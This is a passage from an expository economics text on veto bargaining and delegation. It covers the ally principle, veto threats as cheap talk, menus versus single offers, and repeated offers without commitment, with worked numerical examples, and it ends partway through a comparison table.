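The threshold falls at first because a higher status quo removes the lowest types from the bargain. The density 2v grows fastest near 0 in proportional terms, and this rapid growth made a gap at the bottom of the menu worthwhile. Once the status quo reaches 1/3, the density over the remaining types grows too slowly to make any gap worthwhile.

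The same thing can happen when the proposer has linear loss. Suppose the density rises linearly from 0 at v = 0 to a peak at v = 0.8, then falls linearly to 0 at v = 1. With the status quo at 0, he should offer only 1. If the status quo moves to 0.8, the density falls over the whole range still open to bargaining, so he should offer everything from 0.8 to 1.

### Why a friendly expert gets more freedom

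Alignment has the opposite effect in a standard result about delegation to experts. Bengt Holmström began that literature in 1977 with a principal who lets a better-informed agent with different preferences choose from a permitted set of actions. Holmström showed in 1984 that, if the permitted sets are intervals, an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's gets more freedom under fairly general conditions. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It may fail without the restriction to intervals.

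In the company example from the previous section, only the manager knew θ, and he wanted to invest b more than headquarters did. If headquarters believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its best menu is [b, 1 − b], as Mylovanov (2004) shows in *Veto-Based Delegation*.

No manager wants to invest less than b, so only the upper limit, 1 − b, has any effect. The manager invests θ + b until he reaches that limit, which binds when θ is between 1 − 2b and 1. The average of θ over that range is 1 − b, so the limit is right on average when it binds. A manager with a bias of 0.1 may choose any amount from 0.1 to 0.9, one with a bias of 0.25 may choose any amount from 0.25 to 0.75, and one with a bias of 0.5 has no choice.

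Headquarters wants the investment to vary with what the manager knows, but if it lets him choose, he invests too much. The smaller his bias, the less he overinvests. In veto bargaining, the proposer wants the outcome to be 1 whatever v is, and he offers the veto player a choice only because she might otherwise refuse. The more likely she is to accept what he wants, the less reason he has to compromise. Headquarters could safely let a manager who always agreed with it choose any investment, whereas a veto player known to have the ideal point 1 would be offered only 1, which is what she wants.

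A law may leave details to the executive because officials know more, because the president would veto a stricter bill, or both. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who explained discretion by expertise, argued that Congress gives more discretion to a president who shares its preferences. Kartik and colleagues' model predicts the opposite if the threat of a veto is the only reason for discretion. Craig Volden found in 2002 that, in a model that includes the president's veto, discretion can increase as the two sides' preferences diverge. Expertise is still essential in his model, so the mechanism differs from Kartik and colleagues'.

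### When the uninformed side holds the veto

A veto does not by itself reverse the ally principle, because the principal may hold the veto. In Mylovanov's model, headquarters keeps the veto and sets the default investment that applies if it vetoes a proposal.

In the uniform example, headquarters can get the same result as with its best menu by setting the default at 1 − b. The manager proposes θ + b, or 1 − b if that is lower. From any proposal below 1 − b, headquarters can infer θ and knows that the proposal is too high by b, but it accepts because the default is even higher. If the manager proposes more than 1 − b, headquarters vetoes it and he gets 1 − b.

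A more moderate default would undermine the arrangement. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the default is 0.7. Headquarters would then infer from a proposal of 0.8 that θ is 0.7 and veto it to get exactly what it wants, so the manager would not make that proposal. An extreme default works because headquarters then has no reason to overrule the manager. As the bias falls, the default has to become more extreme, rising from 0.75 at a bias of 0.25 to 0.9 at a bias of 0.1, but the manager still gets more freedom.

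If headquarters cannot choose the default, it may do better to give up its veto. Wouter Dessein proved that, in the uniform case with a default of p, headquarters should give the manager full freedom whenever the manager's bias b is at most (1 − p)/3. With a default of 0.4, for example, the bias can be as high as 0.2.

Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an expert whose preferences don't depend on what he knows. In their example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, adopt an aggressive one or keep the status quo. The mild policy is right in one of two equally likely situations and the aggressive policy is right in the other, but only her adviser knows which situation they are in. She gets 1 from the right policy and −3 from the wrong one. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy and 1 from the mild one in either situation. Both get 0 from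 the status quo.

If she lets him choose between the two policies, he always picks the aggressive one, and she gets −1 on average. She can do better by promising to always approve the mild policy and to approve the aggressive one half the time. Both proposals are then worth 1 to him, so he has no reason to lie. If he proposes the right policy in each situation, her expected payoff is 3/4.

Hu and Lei extend this to a continuous range of situations. The best rule pairs the status quo with one other decision for each report. In their main case, the policy maker vetoes only when the report is above some level, and she vetoes more often the more extreme the report is. She therefore vetoes most often when she and the adviser both want a high outcome, because those are the situations he would most like to claim falsely. In the published version, Hu and Lei show that such a rule is optimal if the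 policy maker is more risk-averse than the adviser about decisions other than the status quo.

Alignment helps the adviser here too. If the aggressive policy were worth 4 to him instead of 2, she could approve it only a quarter of the time, and her expected payoff would fall to 5/8. The rule also requires her to keep her promise to sometimes reject the aggressive policy, even though once he has proposed it, she knows that it is right and would prefer to approve it.

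### When the expert can refuse

The earlier example of regulating a monopolist combines the two motives differently. The regulator wants prices to reflect costs that only the firm knows, but the firm can refuse any price limit by shutting down. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, give conditions under which a price cap is again the best rule, though firms with the highest costs may shut down.

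The regulator has to weigh lower prices against closures. A firm on the verge of closing makes no profit, so if it exits, the regulator loses only the consumers' gain from its product (*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, 2022). That paper gives conditions under which a cap is also better than any rule that uses lotteries over output and closure.

No firm should close if, in addition to the conditions for a cap, higher costs are at least as likely as lower ones and each extra unit of output adds less to consumers' total gain than the one before. The best cap is then just high enough for the firm with the highest cost to break even. If firms were not allowed to shut down, the best cap would be lower, as in the model of Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, and the firms with the highest costs would make losses.

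The best rule can also lead some firms to shut down. Amador and Bagwell consider a case with linear demand, uniformly distributed costs, a fixed cost, and equal weight on profits and consumers' gains. They find that the best price cap is lower than the price that even the lowest-cost firm would choose, so every firm that produces charges the cap. Under a further condition, some high-cost firms shut down.

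Alignment depends on the weight the regulator gives to profits relative to consumers' gains. Suppose that demand is 1 − p at price p, there is no fixed cost, and the cost per unit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best price cap is close to 1/3 if profits get almost no weight and about 0.42 if they get half the weight of consumers' gains. With equal weights, every cap from 1/2 to 1 is equally good. The firm gets more freedom as the regulator puts more weight on profits, as the ally principle predicts.

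Rene Saran's *Monopolistic Screening with Single-Peaked Preferences* (2020) also lets the informed party refuse, and it allows the other side's preferences to depend on the private information. Kartik and colleagues compare their results with Saran's for the case where those preferences don't depend on it and loss is linear. The best menus in that case include full delegation, which the informed party likes most, and intervals with a least acceptable outcome. Where an interval is best, Kartik and colleagues' result that a more aligned veto player gets less choice applies. Saran also gives examples in which other menus do better than any of these.

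### Two kinds of alignment in one model

*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* covers a model in which both effects of alignment can appear together. The agent knows the state θ and has the ideal point θ, while the principal's ideal point is θ + β, where β is a positive constant. The agent can always choose from a menu of outside options. If the density of θ is logconcave, the best rule sets a floor and lets the agent choose any outcome above it or an outside option.

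To see how the floor behaves, use the straight-line densities from before, let both sides have quadratic loss and make 0 the agent's fallback. For positive s, the best floor is

c = (3/2)(β + 1/2 − 1/s),

or no floor at all if this is negative.

| Gap β between the ideal points | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

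A smaller gap β lowers the floor, as the ally principle predicts. A higher slope s raises it, as in veto bargaining, because the agent is less likely to want an outcome near 0 and so less likely to fall back on 0. A friendlier agent therefore gets more choice if his ideal point is closer to the principal's in every state, but less if the states in which he would refuse her demands are less likely.

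With a uniform density, the principal would set a floor of 2β if the agent could not refuse, for the same reason that headquarters set an upper limit of 1 − b. Because the agent can refuse, the principal should set no floor, however large the gap β. As in veto bargaining with a uniform density, a floor would leave the average outcome unchanged and make outcomes vary more around her ideal point.

The paper also proves that if one set of outside options is at least as good as another for every type of agent, the principal gives the agent at least as much choice when he has the better set. In the earlier example, adding a second fallback at 0.5 gave the agent more choice by lowering the proposer's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. The result does not cover moving a single status quo from 0 to q, because that makes refusal more attractive to types above q/2 and less attractive to types below.

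## What does the proposer lose if he can make only one offer, or can only listen first?

A proposer cannot always offer a menu. A school board in New York State asks voters about one budget at a time, and Congress sends the president one version of a bill. The proposer then has to guess which offer will do best, although he may first hear what the veto player says she will accept. In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the best menu is full delegation, which gives him an expected loss of 0.333. His expected loss rises to 0.379 if he makes a single offer after listening, and to 0.407 if he makes one without listening.

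### The best single offer

If the proposer offers a, types above a/2 accept, so his expected utility is

F(a/2)u(0) + [1 − F(a/2)]u(a).

A slightly higher offer gets him a little more from every type above a/2 but loses him the types at a/2. At the best offer below 1, the two effects balance, as they do at the best interval threshold:

2u′(a)[1 − F(a/2)] = f(a/2)[u(a) − u(0)].

The equation for the threshold of an interval menu has the same right side, but its left side includes only the types between a/2 and a. Types above a choose their ideal points from the menu, so raising the threshold gains nothing from them.

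In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the left side is 4(1 − a)(1 − a/2) = 2(1 − a)(2 − a), and the right side is a(2 − a). Dividing both by 2 − a gives 2(1 − a) = a, so the best offer is 2/3. The third of types below 1/3 refuse it, which gives the proposer a loss of 1. The other two thirds accept, which gives him a loss of 1/9. His expected loss is 1/3 + 2/27 = 11/27, and vetoes account for 9/11 of it.

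The veto player's expected loss is only 1/27, which is less than half of the 1/12 she would lose if the proposer knew v.

A proposer loses nothing by making a single offer if the best menu contains only his ideal outcome. Otherwise, as Kartik and colleagues point out, he does strictly worse than with the best menu.

They apply the comparison to criminal trials. In the United States, a jury may convict a defendant of a lesser offence that the prosecutor did not charge, such as manslaughter in a murder case. Suppose the prosecutor can bring only one charge, wants the heaviest possible sentence, and does not know which sentence the jury thinks is right. The charge is a single offer if the jury cannot convict of a lesser offence. If it can, the prosecutor brings the maximum charge and the jury can choose any verdict up to that, which is full delegation.

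In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the rule helps the prosecutor, even though it sounds like a protection for defendants. It raises the average sentence from 4/9, under the best single charge, to 1/2, because juries that would have acquitted now convict of something. If the density is 2v and loss is linear, the rule does protect defendants. Without the rule, the prosecutor would charge the maximum and the average sentence would be 3/4. The rule lowers it to 2/3.

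### What the veto player can say

*Veto Threats* (Matthews 1989) lets the veto player talk before the proposer makes a single offer, which she then accepts or vetoes. Game theorists call her messages cheap talk because they do not bind her or directly affect her payoff. They can matter only by changing what the proposer believes.

The veto player's messages need not affect the offer. If the proposer ignores whatever she says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, and in the uniform example it leads to the same offer of 2/3 as before.

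In the other kind of equilibrium, the proposer learns a little. The veto player will not reveal v exactly, since a type at 0.4 would claim to be at 0.2. Matthews proved that her messages can lead to at most two different offers. Suppose that different messages lead to the offers a and b, with a below b and b below 1. Any type who sends the message for b and then accepts it must like b at least as much as a, so her ideal point is at or above the midpoint (a + b)/2. She would therefore accept anything up to a + b. The proposer could raise b slightly and all these types would still accept, so b cannot have been his best offer. This argument does not apply to an offer of 1, because he has no wish to go higher. The two offers must therefore be 1 and some lower compromise.

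The message that leads to 1 means "I will go along", and the one that leads to the compromise means "I may veto". The exact wording doesn't matter, because each message gets its meaning from the types who send it. Each type sends the message that leads to the offer nearer her ideal point, so the types split at the midpoint between the compromise and 1.

### Solving for the compromise

If the compromise is a, types below the midpoint m = (1 + a)/2 threaten a veto. After hearing the threat, the proposer makes the best single offer to this group, which means that

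2u′(a)[F(m) − F(a/2)] = f(a/2)[u(a) − u(0)].

This is the equation for a single offer without the highest types, who have already agreed to accept 1. With those types gone, fewer would give him more after a higher offer, so he asks for less. Matthews showed that the compromise is always lower than the offer the proposer would make without talk. Cameron and McCarty predict from this that Congress concedes more after a veto threat.

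In the uniform example, the difference in brackets is 1/2 whatever a is. The equation becomes 2(1 − a) = a(2 − a), or a² − 4a + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is a = 2 − √2, about 0.586. The dividing point is 0.793, and the types behave as follows:

- Types below 0.293 threaten, and then veto the compromise.
- Types from 0.293 to 0.5 threaten and accept the compromise. They would have vetoed 1.
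- Types from 0.5 to 0.793 threaten and accept the compromise, but they would also have accepted 1.
- Types above 0.793 say that they will go along, and they accept 1.

The proposer loses 1 on the 29.3% of types who veto and 0.172 on the half who take the compromise, so his expected loss is 0.379.

### Why he believes a threat that may be a bluff

Types between 0.5 and 0.793 are bluffing. The proposer knows that they make up 37% of those who threaten, but he cannot tell them from the others. If he offered 1, the other 63% would refuse and his expected loss would be 0.63, compared with 0.48 if he offered the compromise. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, use four types of president and also explain that the bluff works because some presidents who make the same threat really would veto.

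The promise to go along is credible for a different reason. A type at 0.9 gets 1 if she promises and 0.586 if she threatens, and she prefers 1. The promise's credibility depends on single-peaked preferences. *From Design to Disclosure* notes that a monopolist whose buyers can only talk ends up charging everyone the same price, because all buyers would claim a low willingness to pay. The same paper shows that a veto player who can prove facts about her type, rather than only assert them, can bring about a far wider range of outcomes.

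Matthews calls it ironic that only the compromise is ever vetoed. The proposer makes his ambitious offer only to types who have truthfully said they will accept it. After a threat he asks for less and is still refused 37% of the time, because some types want even less change than the compromise.

Informative talk never hurts the proposer, who could always ignore it, but it can hurt the veto player, as Cameron and McCarty note. In the uniform example, a type at 0.7 gets 0.667 without talk, which is close to her ideal. When threats carry information, she can get 0.586 or 1, which are both further from it. About a fifth of types, those between 0.626 and 0.833, are worse off with talk. On average, though, the veto player's loss falls from 0.037 to 0.023.

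### When talk does not help

An informative equilibrium needs types who prefer 1 to the compromise, not just types who would accept 1. In the earlier example, the veto player's ideal point is either 1/4 or 0.6. If only the lower type threatened to veto, the proposer would respond to the threat by offering 1/2. But the higher type also prefers 1/2 to 1, so she would make the same threat, and he would learn nothing from it.

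If types are spread over all of [0, 1], informative talk is possible whenever the proposer's utility is flat at his ideal point, as under quadratic loss. Kartik and colleagues give a weaker sufficient condition, 2u′(1)[1 − F(1/2)] < f(1/2)[u(1) − u(0)], which means that a proposer offering 1 to everyone would gain by asking for slightly less.

The limit of two messages also appears in richer settings. In *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information*, Chen and Eraslan (2014) study a chair who bargains with two other legislators over a policy and over private benefits such as spending in their districts. Everyone knows where the legislators stand on the policy, but not how much they care about it. A legislator can convey at most whether he will "fight" or "compromise", however close his position is to the chair's. In the classic model of cheap talk, by contrast, the speaker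 reveals more as the two sides' interests converge.

Chen and Eraslan also find that the chair may do worse when either of two legislators could pass the bill than when a single legislator has a veto. With known preferences, a second legislator could only help, since the chair could make the two compete. With private preferences, competition can make a legislator less willing to send the "fight" message, so the chair learns less.

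Threats can also work without conveying any information. Cameron and colleagues describe a model by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao in which Congress knows the president's preferences, but the president suffers a penalty for breaking a public pledge. Suppose v = 0.4 and loss is quadratic. Without a pledge, Congress offers 0.8, which the president likes no better than a veto. If she pledges to refuse anything above 0.4 and the penalty is 0.07, she refuses anything above 0.7. A penalty of 0.16 is enough to get her 0.4. Cameron and colleagues illustrate this model with Ronald Reagan daring Congress to send him a tax increase. For Matthews's model, they cite Bill Clinton's warning that he would veto a 1995 foreign aid bill "in its present form".

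### What a promise would add

Kartik and colleagues observe that informative talk leads to the same outcomes as a menu of the compromise and 1, because the veto player in effect chooses between these two offers by choosing what to say. The proposer could therefore do at least as well by offering a two-option menu, and he could choose a better compromise for it.

After a threat, the dividing point between the two messages lies in the past. If he lowers his offer at that stage, he wins over some types who would have vetoed, but he cannot persuade anyone who has already threatened to take 1 instead. If he fixes a lower compromise in advance, some types near the dividing point choose 1. The balance equation therefore gains a term, where m is again the midpoint (1 + a)/2:

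2u′(a)[F(m) − F(a/2)] = f(a/2)[u(a) − u(0)] + f(m)[u(1) − u(a)].

In the uniform example, the right side equals 1 and the left side is 2(1 − a), so the compromise falls to 1/2 and the proposer's loss to 3/8. He could not achieve this just by saying he would answer a threat with 1/2. If the veto player believed him, types below 3/4 would threaten, and his best offer to that group would be about 0.566. She would foresee this, so some types above 3/4 would also threaten, and the compromise would return to 0.586.

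The table compares the four procedures.

| Procedure | What the veto player can get, besides a veto | Types who veto | Proposer's expected loss | Veto player's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 2/3 | 33% | 0.407 | 0.037 |
| Talk, then a single offer | 0.586 or 1 | 29% | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| Two-option menu fixed in advance | 1/2 or 1 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| Full menu | anything from 0 to 1 | none | 0.333 | 0 |

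The proposer loses 0.074 more with a single offer than with the full menu. Listening first reduces this difference by 0.029, but fixing the compromise in advance reduces it by only another 0.004. Offering every outcome between 0 and 1, instead of just two, removes the remaining 0.042. In this example, he therefore gains much more from offering additional options than from committing to one compromise.

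The veto player's average loss falls along with the proposer's. For the three procedures that include 1, her average loss from each gap in the menu is exactly half of his. When v is evenly spread, both losses rise with the cube of the gap's width, so both players want small gaps. The best single compromise is therefore 1/2, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into two equal gaps.

### When every type prefers the menu

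Kartik and colleagues show that this agreement can also hold for distributions other than the uniform. Under certain conditions, the best interval menu [c, 1] has a threshold c below both the best single offer and the compromise that follows a threat. The menu then includes everything the veto player could get from either of the weaker procedures, so every type can do at least as well with the menu, and some do strictly better.

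The threshold is lower because a concession costs the proposer less when he offers an interval. The benefit of lowering a is the same in all three procedures, namely that some types just below a/2 accept instead of vetoing. The types who then give him less are:

- all types above a/2, if he makes a single offer;
- types from a/2 to (1 + a)/2, if he makes the offer after a threat;
- types from a/2 to a, if he offers the interval [a, 1].

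A proposer who offers an interval is therefore the most willing to compromise.

With density 2v and quadratic loss, the best menu is [1/2, 1]. The equation for a single offer reduces to 2a² + a − 2 = 0, so the proposer offers about 0.781. After a threat, he offers about 0.726. His expected loss is 0.193 with a single offer, 0.178 with talk and 0.161 with the menu. A type at 0.3 vetoes both 0.781 and 0.726 but accepts 1/2, and a type at 0.6 gets exactly what she wants only from the menu. A type at 0.2 vetoes in every case.

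The result needs two assumptions. First, the best interval menu must contain more than the proposer's ideal outcome, since otherwise he would make that single offer anyway. Second, in either the equation for the interval threshold or the one for the compromise after a threat, the left side must start above the right side and fall below it only once as a rises. Without this, an equation could hold at several points, and the order of the solutions would be uncertain. The interval equation satisfies this assumption under the earlier conditions for a unique best interval, which include a logconcave density. Neither assumption is needed when full delegation is best, because the menu then contains every offer between 0 and 1.

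Under these assumptions, the veto player is sure to gain from the best interval. The proposer is sure to gain too only if the best menu of all is an interval. Otherwise he might do better with the two options that talk would give him than with any interval.

### When some types lose

If the best menu has gaps, some types may prefer the weaker procedures. Kartik and colleagues describe the case in which the best menu contains only 1 and a single compromise. That compromise is always lower than the one that follows a threat, partly because the proposer lowers it to push some types towards 1. Those types would have preferred the higher compromise. In the uniform example, if we restrict the proposer to a menu of two options, the compromise is 1/2, compared with 0.586 after a threat. This leaves types between 0.543 and 0.793, a quarter of the total, further from their ideal points.

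A menu can leave the more likely type worse off than a single offer would. In the earlier example with ideal points at 0.4 and 0.6, suppose that the higher type has probability 0.78 and the proposer's loss is linear. His best single offer is 0.8, which both types accept, and his loss is 0.2. Listening first doesn't help him, because the higher type prefers 0.8 to 1 and so would make the same threat as the lower type. His best menu of definite outcomes is {0.2, 1}, which reduces his expected loss to 0.176. The lower type gains, since 0.2 is closer to her ideal point than 0.8. But the higher type now takes 1, which is 0.4 from her ideal point instead of 0.2.

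## What happens if the proposer can come back after a veto?

A proposer who makes a single offer or menu has to stick to it after a veto, but few real proposers can promise to do so. When Barack Obama vetoed a bill in July 2016, he told Congress he would sign a new version that "appropriately addressed these concerns". After a refusal, the proposer learns that the veto player is probably more reluctant than he had hoped, so he wants to try again with a milder offer. She can foresee this, which gives her a reason to refuse offers she prefers to the status quo. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the proposer would often do better if he could bind himself in advance.

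The problem arises only if the proposer is unsure what the veto player wants. Suppose he knows that her ideal point is v = 0.3 and can make two offers. His last offer will be 0.6, which she likes exactly as much as the status quo. Refusing the first offer therefore gains her nothing, so he can get 0.6 at once. According to Cameron and McCarty, David Primo proved in 2002 that the same holds for any number of offers, including infinitely many, and for almost any degree of impatience on either side.

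### Two offers

Most early models of repeated offers under uncertainty allow only two. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, study a setter who makes a second proposal if voters reject the first, and voters who anticipate this. Charles Cameron's 2000 book on presidential vetoes also has a two-period model.

In the uniform example with quadratic loss, if neither player minds waiting, the proposer first offers about 0.80 and, if refused, about 0.52. Types above 0.66, the midpoint between the two, accept the first offer. Types between 0.40 and 0.66 would have accepted 0.80 had it been the last offer, but refuse it to get 0.52. The proposer's expected loss is 0.366, compared with 0.407 from a single offer.

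If the proposer could commit to both offers in advance, he would offer 0.8 and then 0.4, for a loss of 0.36. This is also better than the menu of 1/2 and 1, the best pair that includes his ideal. But once the veto player had refused 0.8, he would rather ask for about 0.49 than keep his promise to offer 0.4. As with the compromise after a threat, he would like to promise a larger concession than he will later want to make.

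Whether the veto player looks ahead matters a great deal. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 model do not. If a setter could make such voters many offers, he could start at 1 and lower his offer in tiny steps. Each type would accept as soon as the offer fell to 2v, so the setter would get almost as much as if he had known v.

A fixed number of offers also gives the proposer some commitment power, since everyone knows that no offer will follow the last one. New York's school boards have this power because they are limited to two votes, while Congress has no such limit.

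### Why a seller cannot keep his price up

Economists first studied the problem of having no final offer by looking at sales of durable goods. In 1972 Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist who sells such a good cannot charge more than it costs to produce, even at the start, because buyers will wait for a lower price. They expect that once the keenest buyers have bought, he will want to cut the price to attract the rest.

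Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to make. A seller who could commit to a price would charge 1/2 forever and earn 1/4 per buyer. If he can't commit, and he and the buyers value a sale next period at 0.99 of a sale now, his opening price is only 1/11 and he earns about 0.045 per buyer in the equilibrium where his price depends only on which buyers are left. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes the price paths for this example when the number of periods is finite. With longer horizons and more patient buyers, the seller starts lower and ends closer to cost.

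When every buyer values the good at more than its cost, the seller gets little more than the lowest value any buyer places on it. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole proved this in 1985, and Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson in 1986. If the same logic applied to vetoes, the proposer would have to keep making concessions until he had no bargaining power left.

### Veto bargaining with no last offer

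Ali and colleagues tested this logic in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (*Econometrica*, 2023). In each period the proposer makes one offer, not a menu. If the veto player accepts, the offer becomes the permanent outcome. If she refuses, the status quo stays for that period and the proposer makes another offer in the next, with no limit on the number of offers.

Both players discount the future by the same factor δ < 1. With utility measured as the gain over the status quo, an agreement after T refusals is worth δᵀ times its immediate value. The results concern values of δ close to 1, which can mean that the players are patient or that offers follow each other quickly. Someone who values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain now has δ = 0.95 if offers come once a year, but δ = 0.99986 if they come daily.

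An equilibrium here requires each player to act in their own best interest after every series of refusals, given what they then believe. The proposer therefore cannot threaten anything he would not want to carry out. He updates his beliefs about v after each refusal.

The proposer can't get more by making repeated offers than he gets from the best mechanism in the static problem. If δ = 0.9, agreeing on 0.8 after two refusals is worth exactly as much to both players as a lottery that gives 0.8 with probability 0.81 and the status quo otherwise. Every delayed agreement is equivalent to a lottery in this way, so by the revelation principle any series of offers and replies amounts to an incentive-compatible mechanism with lotteries. The same limit would apply if he could offer a new menu in every period or if the veto player could talk.

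### Offers that fall step by step

In one kind of equilibrium, the proposer starts high and lowers his offer after each refusal. The highest types accept first, so economists call this skimming. If the lowest type is 0, some of the remaining types would always accept a slightly lower offer, so the proposer has no reason to stop. The veto player knows this and waits until the offer is close to her ideal point.

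A veto player with ideal point 0.8 accepts when the offer is near 0.8 and does not wait for a lower one, because she likes 0.7 less than 0.8. A buyer, in contrast, would like to hold out for the lowest price. As δ approaches 1, every type between 0 and 1 gets her ideal point almost at once, which is the same result as full delegation. If the lowest type is some positive number x below 1/2, the result is instead the menu [2x, 1], since even that type accepts 2x.

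A proposer can always secure about this much. With quadratic loss, a type v prefers an offer a now to her ideal point in the next period if

v² − (v − a)² > δv²,

which means that a is within v√(1 − δ) of v. With δ = 0.9999, she would rather have anything within 1% of her ideal point than wait one more period for the ideal point itself. By lowering his offer 1% at a time, the proposer gets from 1 to 0.1 in about 230 offers, and the delay costs him only about 2% of his gain from the last types. With a higher δ he can take smaller steps and lose even less.

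This settles the matter when full delegation is the best menu and the lowest type is 0 or below. A patient proposer can get no more than the best menu gives him and need not accept less than full delegation, so every equilibrium gives him about the same. In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the right to come back after a veto is therefore worth about as much to him as the full menu. (Commitment can be worthless in other kinds of bargaining too. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali and colleagues find that a proposer with better information values it only if the uninformed side would otherwise approve his proposals just some of the time.)

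When the best menu leaves something out, falling offers cost the proposer part of what commitment would give him.

### Winning over the reluctant type first

Ali and colleagues show how the proposer can avoid this loss when the veto player has two possible types. In the earlier example, losses are linear and the veto player's ideal point is 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose it is 0.6 with probability 0.8. The proposer can get 0.8 from both types, for a loss of 0.2, or offer the menu {0.2, 1}, for an expected loss of 0.16.

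Without commitment, the proposer cannot reproduce this menu by offering 1 first and then 0.2. If the higher type accepted 1, he would infer from a refusal that he faced the lower type, and he would then offer 0.8 instead of 0.2, because she would accept 0.8 too. The higher type foresees this and prefers 0.8 to 1, so she refuses 1. In any equilibrium with falling offers, a patient proposer gets no more than he would by offering 0.8 to both types.

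He can instead make the low offer first. Suppose δ = 0.99:

1. The proposer offers 0.198.
2. The lower type accepts. If she refused, he would take her for the higher type and demand 1 from then on, which she likes less than the status quo.
3. The higher type refuses. For her, 0.198 now is worth exactly as much as 1 in the next period. Relative to the status quo, she gains 0.198 from the first, and 0.2 × 0.99 from the second.
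4. The proposer now knows that he faces the higher type. He offers 1, and she accepts.

Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. The proposer's expected loss, including the loss from delay, is 0.168, and it approaches 0.16 as δ approaches 1. His demand for 1 is credible because a refusal shows that the veto player is not one of the reluctant types, so he has no one left to whom he would want to concede. If his offers fell over time instead, a refusal would leave him with the reluctant types and tempt him to lower his demand.

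If an equilibrium exists, there is one in which the proposer does at least this well. We can construct it from any equilibrium by changing only what happens after a first offer of 0.198, so that this offer leads to the steps above. The proposer then picks his best first offer, and since 0.198 is one of his options, he gets at least what that offer would give him.

The full equilibrium depends on how likely the higher type is. When δ is close to 1, it takes three forms in this example:

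- If her probability is below 0.75, he makes falling offers that end at 0.8. Here the single offer of 0.8 is also the best he could do with a menu.
- If it is between 0.75 and about 0.86, he leapfrogs at once.
- If it is higher, he first offers 1, and the higher type accepts only some of the time. After a refusal he chooses at random between leapfrogging and falling offers. With a probability of 0.9, for example, she accepts two thirds of the time, and a refusal lowers his estimate to 0.75.

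The third form is needed because a proposer who is almost sure that the veto player is the higher type would be impatient to settle with that type first. In all three cases, he does about as well as he would with the best menu of definite outcomes.

The proposer would do even better if he could commit to a schedule of offers. He could demand 1 until the delay had halved the value of an agreement, then offer 0.8. The higher type would be willing to accept 1 at the start, and the proposer's loss would be 0.12. This amounts to a lottery that gives the lower type 0.8 half the time. It beats every menu without lotteries because there are only two types and the veto player's loss is linear, so the general result needs other assumptions.

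### Why a seller cannot do the same

A seller cannot use a low price to sell only to reluctant buyers, because keen buyers would accept it too. The keenest buyers always buy first, so after any refusal the seller is left with those who value the good less.

The difference is largest when the reluctant type is very unlikely. A seller who knows that a buyer values his good at 1 can charge 1. If there is any chance, however small, that the buyer values it at only 0.8, a patient seller without commitment has to charge about 0.8. In the veto example, if the lower type has probability 0.01, the proposer can still keep his loss to about 0.008.

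Simon Board and Marek Pycia showed in 2014 that a seller can recover the power to hold his price when buyers have outside options, because buyers with low values take those options at once. Leapfrogging also removes the low types early, but it needs no outside option beyond the status quo.

### When he gets as much as with commitment

The main theorem of Ali and colleagues covers a continuous range of types. It assumes that:

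- the veto player has quadratic loss, and the proposer's utility is concave;
- the types fill an interval that ends at or below 1, and their density has a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound;
- some interval menu [c, 1] is the best of all mechanisms, including those with lotteries;
- an equilibrium exists for every δ and every such distribution of types.

Then, for any margin, however small, some equilibrium gives the proposer a payoff within that margin of the best menu's if δ is high enough. In that equilibrium, he loses almost nothing by being unable to commit or by having to make one offer at a time. He also does strictly better than with a single offer, unless the best menu contains only his ideal outcome.

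For example, take the earlier density that peaks at 0.36, with linear loss for the proposer. The theorem does not cover that density because it falls to zero at both ends, so let v come from it with probability 0.9 and from the uniform distribution with probability 0.1. The best menu is still [0.6, 1], and types below 0.3 veto it.

Without commitment, the proposer can begin by offering 0. Types below 0.3 accept, which ends the bargaining at the status quo. If the veto player refuses, the proposer next offers something near 1 and lowers his offer in small steps to 0.6. He has no reason to go lower, because every remaining type accepts 0.6. A type at 0.2 has no reason to refuse 0, since all later offers are worse for her than the status quo.

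If the proposer began with any other offer, the players would switch to the falling offers that lead to full delegation, where he does worse. Ali and colleagues construct both this equilibrium and the one with falling offers for cases in which full delegation is not the best menu and either the lowest type is at most 0 or the highest is at most 1/2.

Their main theorem does not depend on this punishment, because the menu [0.6, 1] remains best if the proposer learns that v lies in some narrower range, as long as the range includes everything from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose first that he knows v is at most 0.6. He can offer 0, which types below 0.3 accept, and then 0.6, which everyone else accepts. After the first refusal he believes that v is between 0.3 and 0.6. The cap for that range implies that he cannot improve on 0.6, so he has no reason to change course.

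The proof then adds types just above 0.6, a thin slice at a time. The types in each new slice accept an offer slightly above their ideal points, because they would have to wait for anything better. If they refuse, play continues as it would have without them. Repeating this step extends the result to the whole range. As in the two-type example, the argument shows only that the proposer has an option this good, not that he uses it.

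Leapfrogging is also close to necessary. If the best menu is a unique interval other than full delegation, a proposer who only lowers his offers always gets less than the commitment payoff, however patient the players are. To match the menu [0.6, 1], he would have to stop at 0.6 and leave types below 0.3 with the status quo. But once the higher types have accepted, only those types remain, and he would want to make them an offer too.

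### Which equilibrium to expect

The proposer's expected loss when δ is close to 1 depends on which equilibrium the players are in.

| Procedure | Uniform density, quadratic loss | Density with a peak, linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| A single offer | 0.407 | 0.539 |
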